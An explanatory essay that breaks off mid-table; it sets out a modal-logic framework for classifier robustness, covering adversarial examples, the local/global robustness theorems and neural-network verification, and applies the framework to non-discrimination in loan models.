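# Can one modal logic describe robustness in image classifiers, language models and automated decision systems?

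## How modal logic describes a classifier's robustness

A machine learning system is robust if its behaviour stays the same when its circumstances change a little. Which behaviour and changes matter depends on the system's purpose. A maker of self-driving cars worries about people tampering with the camera's images, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may worry more that people will react to the forecast and make it inaccurate. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) attributes the scattered state of robustness research partly to such differences in purpose and offers a common definition: a target, such as a model's prediction, is robust to a modifier, such as the model's input, if the target stays stable enough under the relevant changes to the modifier.

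Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proposes a more formal common language based on modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with words like "necessarily" and "possibly". He develops it using a program that reads handwritten digits. He claims that the same framework covers models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. If one set of definitions fits all these systems, a theorem about the digit reader also holds for the loan model and the language model without a new proof. The theorem may not apply to them if the definitions fit only superficially.

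### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A small sticker on a stop sign can cause an image classifier to label it as a speed limit sign, even though a person still sees a stop sign. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. To make one, someone changes a correctly labeled input in a way that should not matter, and the classifier gives it a different label. High accuracy does not prevent this, since a classifier can label every picture in its test set correctly and still mislabel a slightly altered copy of each.

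In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an altered input that lies within some distance ε of the original but that the classifier labels differently. They also point out that this definition assumes a change smaller than ε never alters what the picture shows.

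### The language

Modal logic evaluates a sentence at a point, so the same sentence can be true at one point and false at another. Philosophers usually think of the points as possible worlds, and "necessarily φ" is true at a world if φ is true at every world that counts as possible from there. Modal logic also works with other kinds of points and other relations between them. Hornischer replaces worlds with inputs and possibility with similarity, so "necessarily" becomes "robustly".

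The points are called states. An atom is a basic statement about observable behaviour, such as p2, "the model labels this image 2". The operators build longer sentences from atoms:

| Symbol | Read aloud | True at a state s when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | "not φ" | φ is false at s |
| φ ∧ ψ | "φ and ψ" | φ and ψ are both true at s |
| φ → ψ | "if φ, then ψ" | φ is false at s, or ψ is true at s |
| □φ | "robustly φ" | φ is true at every state similar to s |
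| ◇φ | "φ at some similar state" | φ is true at one or more states similar to s |
| Uφ | "everywhere φ" | φ is true at every state of the model |

The diamond ◇φ is an abbreviation for ¬□¬φ. The formula □¬φ means that φ is false at every similar state, so its negation means that φ is true at one or more similar states.

These sentences describe the model's observable behavior, not its internal workings or what it "believes". The sentence ¬p2 means only that the model does not output the label 2. This is a large part of why the framework looks portable. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), who name Hornischer's paper as their main inspiration, note in *Robust Classification in ML* that a logic that ignores the classifier's internal architecture can apply to both neural networks and decision trees. The general idea predates both papers. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) already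 had atoms for the features of an input, atoms for the classifier's decision, and two boxes ranging over different sets.

For the digit reader, Hornischer uses ten atoms, p0 to p9, one for each digit. A state is an image, written as a list of numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. Similarity is a matter of distance. If one image has pixel values x₁, …, xₙ and another has y₁, …, yₙ, the distance between them is

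√((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²),

and the images are similar if this comes to less than a fixed threshold ε, for which he suggests 0.1. Take an image of a hundred pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Changing one pixel by 0.09 gives a distance of 0.09, which is within the threshold. So does changing all hundred pixels by 0.009. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, which is far outside it.

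This reading of □ is uniform because it uses the same ε for every image. Hornischer also considers a non-uniform reading, in which ε may differ from image to image, and a probabilistic reading, in which □φ requires only that φ be likely enough.

### Five images on a line

To see how the operators work, suppose there are just five images, A to E, which lie along a line. The distance between two images is the difference between their positions. The threshold is 0.1, and every image is similar to itself.

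| Image | Position | Model's label | Similar images | p2 | □p2 | ◇p2 | p2 → □p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 2 | A, B | true | true | true | true |
| B | 0.06 | 2 | A, B, C | true | true | true | true |
| C | 0.12 | 2 | B, C, D | true | false | true | false |
| D | 0.18 | 3 | C, D | false | false | true | true |
| E | 0.30 | 3 | E | false | false | false | true |

The model labels A and B as 2, and it gives every similar image the same label, so □p2 is true at both. It also labels C as 2, but it labels D, which is only 0.06 away, as 3. So p2 ∧ ¬□p2 is true at C, meaning the model labels the image 2, but not robustly. An attacker can turn C into D with a change within the similarity threshold.

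D and E both get the label 3, but ◇p2 is true at D and false at E, because D has a neighbour with the label 2 and E has none. At E, the model therefore robustly does not assign the label 2, which is written □¬p2.

The label at B is robust, so □p2 is true there. But C is similar to B and □p2 is false at C, so □□p2 is false at B, which means the label's robustness is not itself robust. This can happen because similarity is not transitive. A is similar to B and B is similar to C, but A and C are 0.12 apart, too far to count as similar.

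### Local and global robustness

Local robustness concerns a single image. The model is locally robust at A for the label 2 because □p2 is true at A. But whoever deploys the model will run it on images that nobody has checked, so they want the model to be robust whenever it answers 2. The model is globally robust for the label 2 if p2 → □p2 is true at every realistic image, or equivalently if U(p2 → □p2) is true. The model in the example is not, because p2 is true at C but □p2 is false there. Global robustness also fails for the label 3, since D gets that label and its neighbour C does not.

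Engineers who verify neural networks make a similar distinction between local and global robustness. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a network locally robust at an input if every input within distance ε gets the same label. This is the uniform □ applied to a label, except that the two definitions differ on whether a distance of exactly ε counts. Their global robustness concerns a chosen numerical output of the network instead of its label. Within a box of inputs, where each pixel may have any value between fixed limits, that output must differ by at most δ between any two inputs no more than ε apart.

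A global guarantee is much harder to get because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network with both inputs free to vary, whereas a local check only has to bound what one run can do near a given input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that local tools can handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier tool for the kind of global robustness it studies could handle 15 and its new tool can handle 500. In practice, designers often want something in between, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the ideal as local robustness around all the "relevant" inputs.

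Hornischer similarly restricts global robustness to images that a person would recognise as realistic, which leaves out random patterns of pixels. If every possible combination of pixel values counted as a state, one could fade a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 3 in steps as small as one likes. The label would have to change somewhere along the way, and the images just before and after the change would be similar. So p2 → □p2 would fail for any classifier that ever answers both 2 and 3, however well trained. Engineers who do include every combination allow for this in other ways. The δ in the definition that Fukuda and colleagues use lets the output change gradually, and Athavale and colleagues require two similar inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident about both. According to Hornischer's no-go theorem, four plausible principles about robustness and trustworthiness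 lead to triviality. Whether the realistic images have gaps that no such fade can cross matters a great deal for this theorem.

The restriction can also make a label count as robust too easily. Suppose someone decides that D is not a realistic image and removes it. C is now similar only to B and itself, both with the label 2, so □p2 becomes true at C and the label 2 becomes globally robust, even though the network has not changed. This is a particular problem for adversarial examples, because a digit overlaid with carefully computed noise is arguably not an image that anyone would meet in practice. Leaving it out can make □p2 true at the original image even though the attack works. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by separating the altered inputs that an attacker may use from the inputs where an attack may start.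 Hornischer's model uses one set for both, so that set has to be wide enough to include the attacks.

### Robust and correct

A robust label can still be wrong. Image E and every image similar to it get the label 3, so □p3 is true at E even if E is in fact a sloppily written 2. The language cannot express this mistake, because its atoms describe only the model's answers, not what the images show. Pichler and Tagliaferri partly fill this gap by adding statements about the content of the image. Their logic can express, for instance, the claim that every image the model robustly labels 8 contains two clearly defined circles.

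Tramèr and colleagues found that the demand for robustness can produce errors. They changed 20 pixels in a picture of a 3 so that it became a picture of a 5, and models trained to be very robust still labelled it 3. They also tested a digit classifier with a mathematical certificate. For 87% of test images, the certificate guaranteed the correct label on every version of the image in which no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Within that limit, they altered test images to try to make people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The certificate was sound, but people no longer gave the original label to 88% of the hand-altered images, and □ at the original image requires the model to keep that label.

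The researchers built these images as worst cases, and 0.4 is a generous limit. With Hornischer's ε of 0.1, every pixel must change by less than 0.1, so a clear 3 seems unlikely to become a 5. But this threshold also excludes the sticker on the stop sign, which changes some pixels by far more. A better measure of distance would solve both problems, but none is known. It would have to place every image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

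### Trustworthy behaviour

Trusting a classifier takes more than robustness. Hornischer writes T for the set of trustworthy behaviours and deliberately leaves it undefined. If p2 belongs to T, then when the model answers 2, we can trust that the image shows a 2. He doubts that anyone can say exactly what such trust requires. For now one assumption about T is enough: if a behaviour φ belongs to T, then φ → □φ is true at every state, which means that trustworthy behaviour is robust. This does not make all robust behaviour trustworthy, as the robustly wrong classifier shows.

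The assumption resembles a popular view in the theory of knowledge, that knowledge has to be safe, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge, since the same glance a minute later would have misled her. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this idea to machine learning. He describes a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays and tests very well, partly because it has picked up on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. He argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that accuracy alone does not put them in that position. This demand is stronger than Hornischer's assumption, but both concern what would have happened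 in similar cases.

### The claim that the framework extends

Hornischer makes the claim about other systems in section 2.4 of his paper. The operators stay as they are. What changes is the choice of states, atoms and similarity:

| System | State | Example of an atom | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | an image | the model labels it 2 | less than ε apart in pixel distance |
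| Loan model | a list of an applicant's features | the model recommends a loan | identical outside protected attributes |
| Language model | a prompt | the next word is "shining" | synonymous prompts |

A protected attribute is a personal feature, such as gender or disability, that a decision must not depend on. A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model to continue, such as Hornischer's example "The sun is". He also allows richer states, which might include the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Robustness could then require the same label from a network trained on the same data in a different order.

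Global robustness takes the same form for each model. For the loan model, p_loan → □p_loan means that whenever the model recommends a loan for someone, it would also recommend one for any applicant who differs from that person only in gender, disability status or another protected attribute. For the language model, p_shining → □p_shining means that if the model continues a prompt with "shining", it continues every synonymous prompt with "shining".

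## The digit classifier: what the logic proves

The digit classifier is globally robust for the label 2 if, whenever it answers 2 on an image, it also answers 2 on every similar image. Hornischer proves in Theorem 1 that, if the images are connected, a classifier can meet this requirement only by answering 2 on every image or on none. The same holds for any other behaviour that the language can describe.

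The theorem uses the uniform reading of □, with one ε for all images. "Connected" means one can turn any realistic image into any other by changing the pixel values continuously, without passing through an unrealistic image. Hornischer finds it intuitively plausible that the realistic images are connected, but doesn't argue for it because his main theorem doesn't need it.

### From a 1 to a 7

A white 1 on a black grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which the classifier labels 1, would become a 7 if a bar were added at the top. Suppose the bar covers 25 pixels, each black (0) in the 1 and white (1) in the 7. These pixels can be brightened one at a time, starting next to the stem and moving along the bar, in twenty steps of 0.05 each. This takes 500 steps in total. Only one pixel changes at each step, so the distance between consecutive images is 0.05, within the threshold of 0.1. The intermediate images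 show a 1 with a flag of growing length, and many people write a 1 that way.

Now suppose the classifier is globally robust for the label 1.

1. It labels the starting image 1, so p1 is true there.
2. Since p1 → □p1 is true at every image, □p1 is true at the starting image.
3. The next image is similar to the starting image, so p1 is true there too.
4. Steps 2 and 3 apply again at each new image, and after 500 rounds p1 is true at the finished 7.

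So the classifier labels a clear 7 as a 1. By the same reasoning, it gives that label to every image that a chain can reach, which is every image if the set is connected.

The general proof still has to show that any continuous path breaks up into finitely many short steps. We can treat the path as the motion of a point from time 0 to time 1. Because the motion is continuous and has a beginning and an end, there is a length of time r such that the point's positions at any two times less than r apart are less than ε apart. (Mathematicians call this uniform continuity.) If we divide the time from 0 to 1 into equal pieces shorter than r, the point's positions at the ends of the pieces form the chain.

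A smaller ε makes the chain longer but does not break it. Hornischer also points out that the proof works for any connected similarity relation, meaning one where a finite chain of similar states links any two states. The relation need not involve a distance. A better measure of similarity between digits would therefore help only if it left some states with no chain between them.

Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson imagines someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If she could always know when she feels cold, and could know it only if she still felt cold a millisecond later, then she would still feel cold at noon. Williamson concludes that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

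### The same obstacle without modal logic

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) independently prove a similar result: no classifier with real-valued inputs is globally robust for any ε, unless it gives every input the same label. As in the fade from a 2 into a 3, the label has to change somewhere on a straight line between two inputs with different labels. They count every combination of values as a possible input, so the line never leaves the set of inputs. Their result is therefore the special case of Theorem 1 that excludes no images as unrealistic.

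They illustrate it with a classifier that takes a single number as input. Its five training points are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4, labelled 0, and 0.7 and 1.0, labelled 1. The trained classifier gets all five right and switches labels at about 0.6946. The training point closest to the switch is 0.7, where changes smaller than about 0.0054 don't alter the label. Someone who checks only the training points will therefore call the classifier robust for ε = 0.005, although an arbitrarily small change alters the label at the switch.

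Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that the usual experiments, which test local robustness at sampled inputs, are misguided. They single out VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks, and write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". That claim is too strong, because a program that proves □p2 at one image has established a fact about that image, and finding another image where robustness fails does not refute it. Their example does show that no number of local results proves global robustness.

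The result also holds for inputs that change in fixed steps, as long as ε is at least as large as the smallest step. Ordinary greyscale images store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step is about 0.004, and an ε of 0.1 is easily large enough to link images in chains of small changes. If every pixel had to be fully black or fully white, the smallest possible change would have a distance of 1, which is larger than ε. Each image would then be similar only to itself, and every classifier would be trivially globally robust.

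### Four principles and a paradox

Hornischer's main theorem, the no-go theorem, limits how far we can avoid Theorem 1 by giving □ a different meaning. It leaves open what □ means and assumes only some minimal logical laws and four principles about robustness and the set T of trustworthy behaviours. In the formulas below, ∨ means "or", and ¬U¬ in front of a sentence means that the sentence is true at one or more states.

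| Principle | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour. | □φ → φ |
| Robustness | Wherever a trustworthy behaviour occurs, it occurs robustly. | φ → □φ, for φ in T |
| Countermodels | If a trustworthy behaviour is absent somewhere, it is robustly absent somewhere. | ¬φ → ¬U¬□¬φ, for φ in T |
| Moore-closure | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that nobody can trick the model into it. | if φ is in T, so is φ ∨ □¬φ |

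Together the principles imply that ◇φ and □φ are equivalent for every φ in T. If a trustworthy behaviour occurs at one similar state, it occurs at all of them. Hornischer calls this triviality.

Countermodels is easy to accept for a label. The model may not label an image on the border between a 1 and a 7 as a 7, even though a similar image might get that label. But there should be some image that the model robustly does not label 7, such as a clear 2 or a completely black square. Moore-closure is less obvious. The sentence φ ∨ □¬φ is true at an image if the model shows φ there, or if no similar image would make it do so. Hornischer argues that if we trust the model when it answers 2, we must have reason to think that a tiny change could not trick it into answering 2, and that this reason makes the second claim trustworthy as well. The principle gets its name from sentences of the form "p,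 but I do not know that p", which philosophers associate with G. E. Moore and which can be true but never known by their speaker.

The proof adapts a paradox about knowledge that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 and credited to an anonymous referee, much later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. Suppose every truth could be known by someone, and p is a truth nobody knows. Then "p, and nobody knows p" is also a truth, so someone could know it. That person would know p and also know that nobody knows p, which is impossible. So if every truth could be known, each one is already known by someone.

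In Hornischer's version, robustness replaces knowledge and a borderline image replaces the unknown truth. Let φ be trustworthy, and suppose that the model does not show φ at an image s but does show it at a similar image. Then ¬φ ∧ ◇φ is true at s, so its negation, φ ∨ □¬φ, is false at s. Since φ ∨ □¬φ is trustworthy by Moore-closure, Countermodels implies that it is robustly false at some image t, which means that □(¬φ ∧ ◇φ) is true at t.

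But no image can be robustly borderline. If the model robustly shows two behaviours together, it robustly shows each of them, so □¬φ and □◇φ are both true at t. By Factivity, ◇φ is also true at t. Since ◇φ abbreviates ¬□¬φ, this contradicts □¬φ. So there is no borderline image s, and φ is true wherever ◇φ is. By Robustness, □φ is true there too. Conversely, by Factivity, □φ implies φ, and φ implies ◇φ.

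### Triviality within clusters

A cluster is a set of images linked to one another by chains of similar images. On the uniform reading, triviality means that a trustworthy behaviour occurs at every image in a cluster or at none of them. If such chains connect all images, there is only one cluster, and Theorem 1 follows.

The earlier example had five images on a line and a threshold of 0.1. A, B, C and D, at 0.00, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18, form one cluster, and E, at 0.30, forms another. A classifier that labels A to D as 2 and E as 3 is globally robust for both labels. So triviality does not prevent a classifier from telling digits apart, provided that the gaps between clusters fall where the digits change. But if D shows a 3, a globally robust classifier must mislabel either D or all of A, B and C.

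Hornischer accepts that triviality can be harmless, even welcome, when the classes are neatly separated. It is a problem in tasks where many inputs have neighbours of both kinds within ε. Handwriting looks like such a task, because a 1 easily turns into a 7. A fixed collection of scanned digits may well have gaps because it is finite, but a deployed classifier will also meet digits that fall into those gaps.

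This also means that a failure of global robustness isn't always a fault. Somewhere between the 1 and the 7, people change their answer too. A classifier that matched their judgement perfectly would switch labels between two similar images, and a verification program would report the pair as a counterexample. The problem is easier to see at larger distances. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand, and people no longer read most of them as the original digit.

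### Three readings of □

Hornischer then tests the principles on three readings of □. He takes T to contain exactly the globally robust behaviours for the uniform and non-uniform readings, but leaves open what T contains for the probabilistic reading.

| Reading | □φ is true at s when | Which principle fails | Trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | φ is true at every image closer than a fixed ε | none | yes |
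| Non-uniform | φ is true at every image within some distance above zero | Countermodels | no |
| Probabilistic | φ has probability above τ under a measure attached to s | Factivity, and sometimes others | not always |

He takes the first row as support for the principles, since they are all true on the most straightforward definition of robustness. The support is weaker than it looks, because Countermodels holds there only trivially. Suppose φ is globally robust but false at s. If φ were true at a similar image t, then □φ would be true at t, and φ would be true at s because s is similar to t. So φ is false at every image similar to s, and s itself is the required countermodel. This reasoning uses only Robustness and the symmetry of similarity, and it already rules out borderline images without Moore-closure or Fitch. The no-go theorem therefore adds little to what one could prove directly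 about the uniform reading, though it matters for the other two readings.

#### Some distance, however small

Suppose the images lie on a continuous line, and the classifier labels an image 2 if its position is below 0.15 and 3 otherwise. At 0.14, every image closer than 0.01 gets the label 2. At 0.149 the safe distance is only 0.001, and it keeps shrinking as the images approach 0.15, but it never reaches zero for an image labelled 2. On the non-uniform reading, the label 2 is therefore globally robust. The chain argument fails because no single step size is safe for all these images.

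The non-uniform reading also has a practical advantage. Researchers disagree about how to measure the distance between images, but on this reading the usual measures all give the same result, because any neighbourhood under one measure contains a smaller neighbourhood under another.

The principle Countermodels fails. The sentence p2 ∨ □¬p2 is false only at 0.15, the one image that does not get the label 2 but has images with that label arbitrarily close by. It would be robustly false only if a whole stretch of images were borderline in this way. This loss seems minor. Countermodels still holds for p2 itself, because at 0.30 the model robustly does not answer 2. Which principle fails also depends on what T contains. Hornischer notes that if T excludes behaviours that occur everywhere except on a thin boundary, Countermodels holds again and Moore-closure fails.

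The main drawback is that almost any classifier counts as globally robust. Suppose a network computes the probability that a picture shows a stop sign and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.9. Ordinary networks are continuous, so tiny changes to the picture change this probability only slightly. If a picture gets 0.9001, there is some small distance within which all pictures stay above 0.9. The answer "yes" is therefore globally robust however badly the network was trained, even if an attacker can overturn it with an invisible change. Setting a minimum distance would fix this, but that amounts to a uniform ε, which makes the property trivial again.

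Whether "yes" is globally robust also depends on whether the threshold is strict, a detail that nobody could observe. If the network answers "yes" at 0.9 or above, instead of only above 0.9, a picture with exactly 0.9 can have neighbours just below the threshold, and "yes" is then no longer globally robust. Even with the strict threshold, only "yes" is guaranteed to be robust. In the example on the line, the image at 0.15 gets the label 3 but has 2s within every distance, however small, so the label 3 is not robust. On a connected set of images this always happens to at least one label, because such a set cannot be divided into several regions that each leave some room around every member. Izza and Marques-Silva prove the equivalent claim for their classifiers, that there is always an input where local robustness fails for every ε. If the classifier must always answer, non-uniform robustness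 can therefore hold for some of the ten digits but never for all ten.

#### A bell curve around each image

The probabilistic reading replaces the sharp limit at ε with a bell curve centred on each image, so that nearby images count for more than distant ones. A behaviour is robust if its probability under the curve is above a threshold τ, which Hornischer suggests setting at 0.7. His formal results cover only finitely many states, so a curve over a continuous range of images illustrates the idea but falls outside his theorem.

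Take the same line of images, with the labels changing at 0.15, and give each curve a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Position | Label | Probability of label 2 | Probability of label 3 | Label robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 98% | 2% | yes |
| 0.10 | 2 | 84% | 16% | yes |
| 0.14 | 2 | 58% | 42% | no |
| 0.16 | 3 | 42% | 58% | no |
| 0.20 | 3 | 16% | 84% | yes |

Between about 0.124 and 0.176, neither label is robust, which is a sensible description of a decision boundary. Unlike the non-uniform reading, this one does not pass every continuous classifier. But p2 → □p2 is false at 0.14, so the label 2 still isn't globally robust. With equally wide curves and a straight boundary, there are always images just inside the boundary where the label has a probability close to one half. One could make the curves narrower near the boundary, but that would bring back the weakness of the non-uniform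 reading.

Hornischer uses a model with two states, a and b, and a τ of 2/3 to show that a behaviour can be globally robust without being trivial. The behaviour occurs only at a, and T contains only a. The measure at a gives a probability 3/4 and b probability 1/4, while the measure at b gives each of them 1/2. The behaviour is robust at a. At b, neither the behaviour nor its absence has a probability above 2/3, so the behaviour is robustly absent nowhere and Countermodels fails. The example depends on b having a lower probability at a than a has at b, an asymmetry that bell curves of equal width do not have.

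Factivity fails on this reading because a high probability does not guarantee truth. The no-go theorem still applies, since its proof needs only that □◇φ implies ◇φ and □φ implies ◇φ. Hornischer shows that both implications hold if τ is at least one half and every state gives itself a probability of at least 1 − τ. A bell curve over a continuum gives each image a probability of zero, so extending the theorem to that case requires a different argument.

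The probabilistic reading suits random noise much better than deliberate attacks. Suppose 1% of the images around a clear 2, weighted by the curve, get the label 3. Then □p2 is true at the clear 2, although an attacker who searches for that 1% may well find it. Because Factivity fails, □p2 is true even at a mislabelled image if nearly all its neighbours get the label 2.

It also means that two behaviours can each be robust without being robust together. If an image's neighbours get the label 1 with probability 0.2 and the label 7 with probability 0.2, the model avoids each label with probability 0.8, which counts as robust. But it avoids both with a probability of only 0.6, which is too low to count. Hornischer links this to the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose although one of them has to win.

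### Robustness for confident answers only

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) keep a fixed limit on the changes but do not require robustness for images near the boundary. A classifier gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. They define its confidence in that label as the label's score minus the next highest score. They guarantee that if the confidence is at least c, no allowed change alters the label.

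The modal language can express this with an extra atom q2, "the model labels this image 2 with confidence at least c". The guarantee is then that q2 → □p2 is true at every image. This stops the chain after one step. The next image gets the label 2, but perhaps with confidence below c, and then the guarantee implies nothing about the image after it. The guarantee no longer has the form φ → □φ, so neither theorem applies. It also doesn't cover answers with confidence below c, so it is of little use if c has to be very high.

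Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a program, VHAGaR, that calculates how high c has to be. It puts two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the altered image, into a single optimisation problem and searches for the most confident answer that an allowed change can overturn. Each such answer it finds raises the lower bound on c, and each possibility it rules out can lower the upper bound. They tested every pair of digits on several small networks with a time limit of three hours. The table gives a selection of their average results, as percentages of the highest confidence that any input can produce.

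| Network | Allowed change | Lowest safe c | Highest confidence on a dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, trained to resist attacks | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, trained to resist attacks | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| 550 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| 2,077 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
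| 2,077 neurons | rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 42% |

For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the safe level is above the highest confidence that either network reaches on a real digit, so on average the guarantee covers none of the images in the dataset. For changes of up to 0.05, it covers some. These limits are much looser than Hornischer's, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces a distance of 2.8 rather than 0.1. A rotation of 10 degrees, which hardly affects a human reader, requires far more confidence than the largest network shows on any real digit.

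The levels may be higher than necessary, because VHAGaR searches all possible inputs, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say they would restrict it to meaningful images if a formal definition of those existed. For comparison, they also searched for overturned answers only around the dataset's 70,000 images. For the network with 100 neurons and changes of up to 0.1, the most confident answer they could overturn this way was at 42%, against 80% with VHAGaR. The level needed for realistic images lies between the two. Izza and Marques-Silva are right to distrust tests at sampled inputs if that level is close to 80%, but if it is close to 42%, most of the difference comes from unrealistic images.

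The networks are also tiny, and the newer tool of Athavale and colleagues has not changed this much.

A classifier may also abstain when it is unsure. Izza and Marques-Silva mention proposals to train classifiers to flag inputs whose labels they cannot guarantee. Suppose that, of the five images on the line, the model labels A and B as 2, abstains on C, and labels D and E as 3. Then no image labelled 2 is similar to one labelled 3, because the closest such pair, B and D, are 0.12 apart. If a stands for "the model abstains", the formula p2 → □(p2 ∨ a) is true at every image.

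The label 2 still isn't globally robust, since B gets it and the similar image C does not. Abstention protects against a wrong digit, but an attacker can still turn B into C so that the classifier gives no answer. This would be dangerous if a car relied on a similar classifier to recognise stop signs.

### Robust regions that people choose

Hornischer suggests another way to save the non-uniform reading, by replacing pixel distance with a notion of closeness that matches human perception. Pichler and Tagliaferri take up this idea in a logic where a person picks out the images on which the classifier's label should be stable. For example, someone might require robustness for clear stop signs but tolerate mistakes about parking signs or pictures taken in terrible weather.

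The chosen regions then determine what □ means. One starts with these regions and adds every overlap between them, every union of those regions and overlaps, the empty set, and the set of all images. Mathematicians call such a collection a topology and its members open sets. □φ is true at an image if φ is true throughout some open set containing that image. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that this is the smallest topology that makes the chosen regions robust, so it adds no robustness beyond what the choices imply.

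The example has eight images. The classifier labels s1 to s5 as 8 and s6 to s8 as 7, and the modeller declares only s1, s2 and s3 to be robust 8s. The open sets are the empty set, {s1, s2, s3} and the set of all eight images. So □p8 is true at s1, s2 and s3 and false at the untidy 8s, s4 and s5. The behaviour "the model finds two clear circles" occurs at exactly s1, s2 and s3, so it is globally robust, although the modeller did not specify this.

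This avoids triviality, but Countermodels fails again, this time for a simple behaviour and not just for a complicated sentence about borderline images. Every nonempty open set overlaps {s1, s2, s3}, so there is no image, not even a 7, at which the model robustly fails to find two circles. For the same reason, □¬p8 is false at all three 7s. The modeller can correct this by declaring robust regions for the other digits as well. If she declares s6 a robust 7, then {s6} is open and □¬p8 becomes true there. The result for p8 therefore depends on what she declares about the 7s, although the classifier has not changed.

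More worryingly, □p8 is true at s1 because the modeller declared it, whether or not anyone has tried to attack s1. If she declared all five 8s robust, the label 8 would be globally robust by definition. Pichler and Tagliaferri partly address this by proposing to train the classifier with separate labels for robust and ordinary 8s, so that it learns a core region inside a larger one. But "robust 8" is one more label the network can get wrong, and an attacker may be able to push an image into or out of the core as easily as across any other boundary. They report no experiments on this. Their logic lets people state which images a classifier should treat robustly and work out what follows, but checking whether the classifier does so still requires a verifier like VHAGaR, which is restricted by its pixel limits and to small networks.

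## A model that decides on loans

Nobody has a fully satisfactory account of which images of digits count as similar, but rules against discrimination offer one for loan applicants. A state is now a list of an applicant's features, p_loan means that the model grants that applicant a loan, and two applicants are similar if they differ at most in protected attributes.

### Triviality as a ban on discrimination

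This relation is an equivalence relation, which means it has three properties. Every applicant is similar to herself. If Ann is similar to Ben, then Ben is similar to Ann. If Ann is similar to Ben and Ben to Cem, then Ann is similar to Cem, because all three have the same income, the same job and so on. Pixel distance lacks the third property, which is why small steps could lead from a 1 to a 7. Here, everyone in a chain of similar applicants is similar to the first applicant, however long the chain is.

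The applicants therefore fall into separate groups, which are the clusters of the loan model. Everyone in a group is similar to everyone else in it and to nobody outside it. If the protected attributes are gender, with two recorded values, and disability, recorded as yes or no, each group has four members.

Suppose that p_loan is globally robust. If one member of a group gets a loan, every member does, so the model makes the same decision throughout each group, which is also what triviality means here. Triviality was a defect in the digit classifier, but in the loan model it is the ban on discrimination. It follows from the definitions, without the no-go theorem.

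Theorem 1 does not apply here because it requires chains that link all states, and no chain leads from one group to another. The model can therefore still treat different groups differently. Three yes-or-no features outside the protected attributes give eight groups, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to decide on loans without discriminating. If all applicants were in one group, the model could only approve everyone or reject everyone.

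If T contains the globally robust behaviours, the four principles behind the no-go theorem also hold, for the same reasons as on the uniform reading for digits. The theorem transfers to the loan model, as Hornischer claims, but its result is no longer surprising.

### A logic that mentions the features

Hornischer's atoms describe only what the model does, so his language cannot express which features a decision depends on. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, developed a modal logic that can. It has atoms for the features, each of which is true or false, and for the decisions. It also has an operator [X] for each finite set X of features. The formula [X]φ is true at a state if φ is true at every state that agrees with it on the features in X, whatever the other features are.

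If X is empty, there is nothing to agree on, so [X] is the universal operator U. If X contains all the features outside the protected attributes, [X] is the loan model's □. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of using the operator, which are to name the few features to hold fixed, or to name the few to vary and hold the rest fixed. A test for discrimination uses the second, since it varies gender and holds the other features fixed.

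Write N for the set of non-protected features. The rule against discrimination is then

U((p_loan → [N]p_loan) ∧ (¬p_loan → [N]¬p_loan)).

Liu and Lorini use this formula for any classifier whose decision depends only on the features in N. Their running example is Alice, who has a job, rents a flat in the city centre and applies for a loan. The model grants loans to applicants who have a job and either are male or own property. The table compares Alice with three other people who also have jobs and live in the city centre. Gender is the only protected attribute.

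| Applicant | Male | Owns property | Loan | [N]p_loan | p_loan → [N]p_loan | ¬p_loan → [N]¬p_loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | no | no | no | false | true | false |
| Bob | yes | no | yes | false | false | true |
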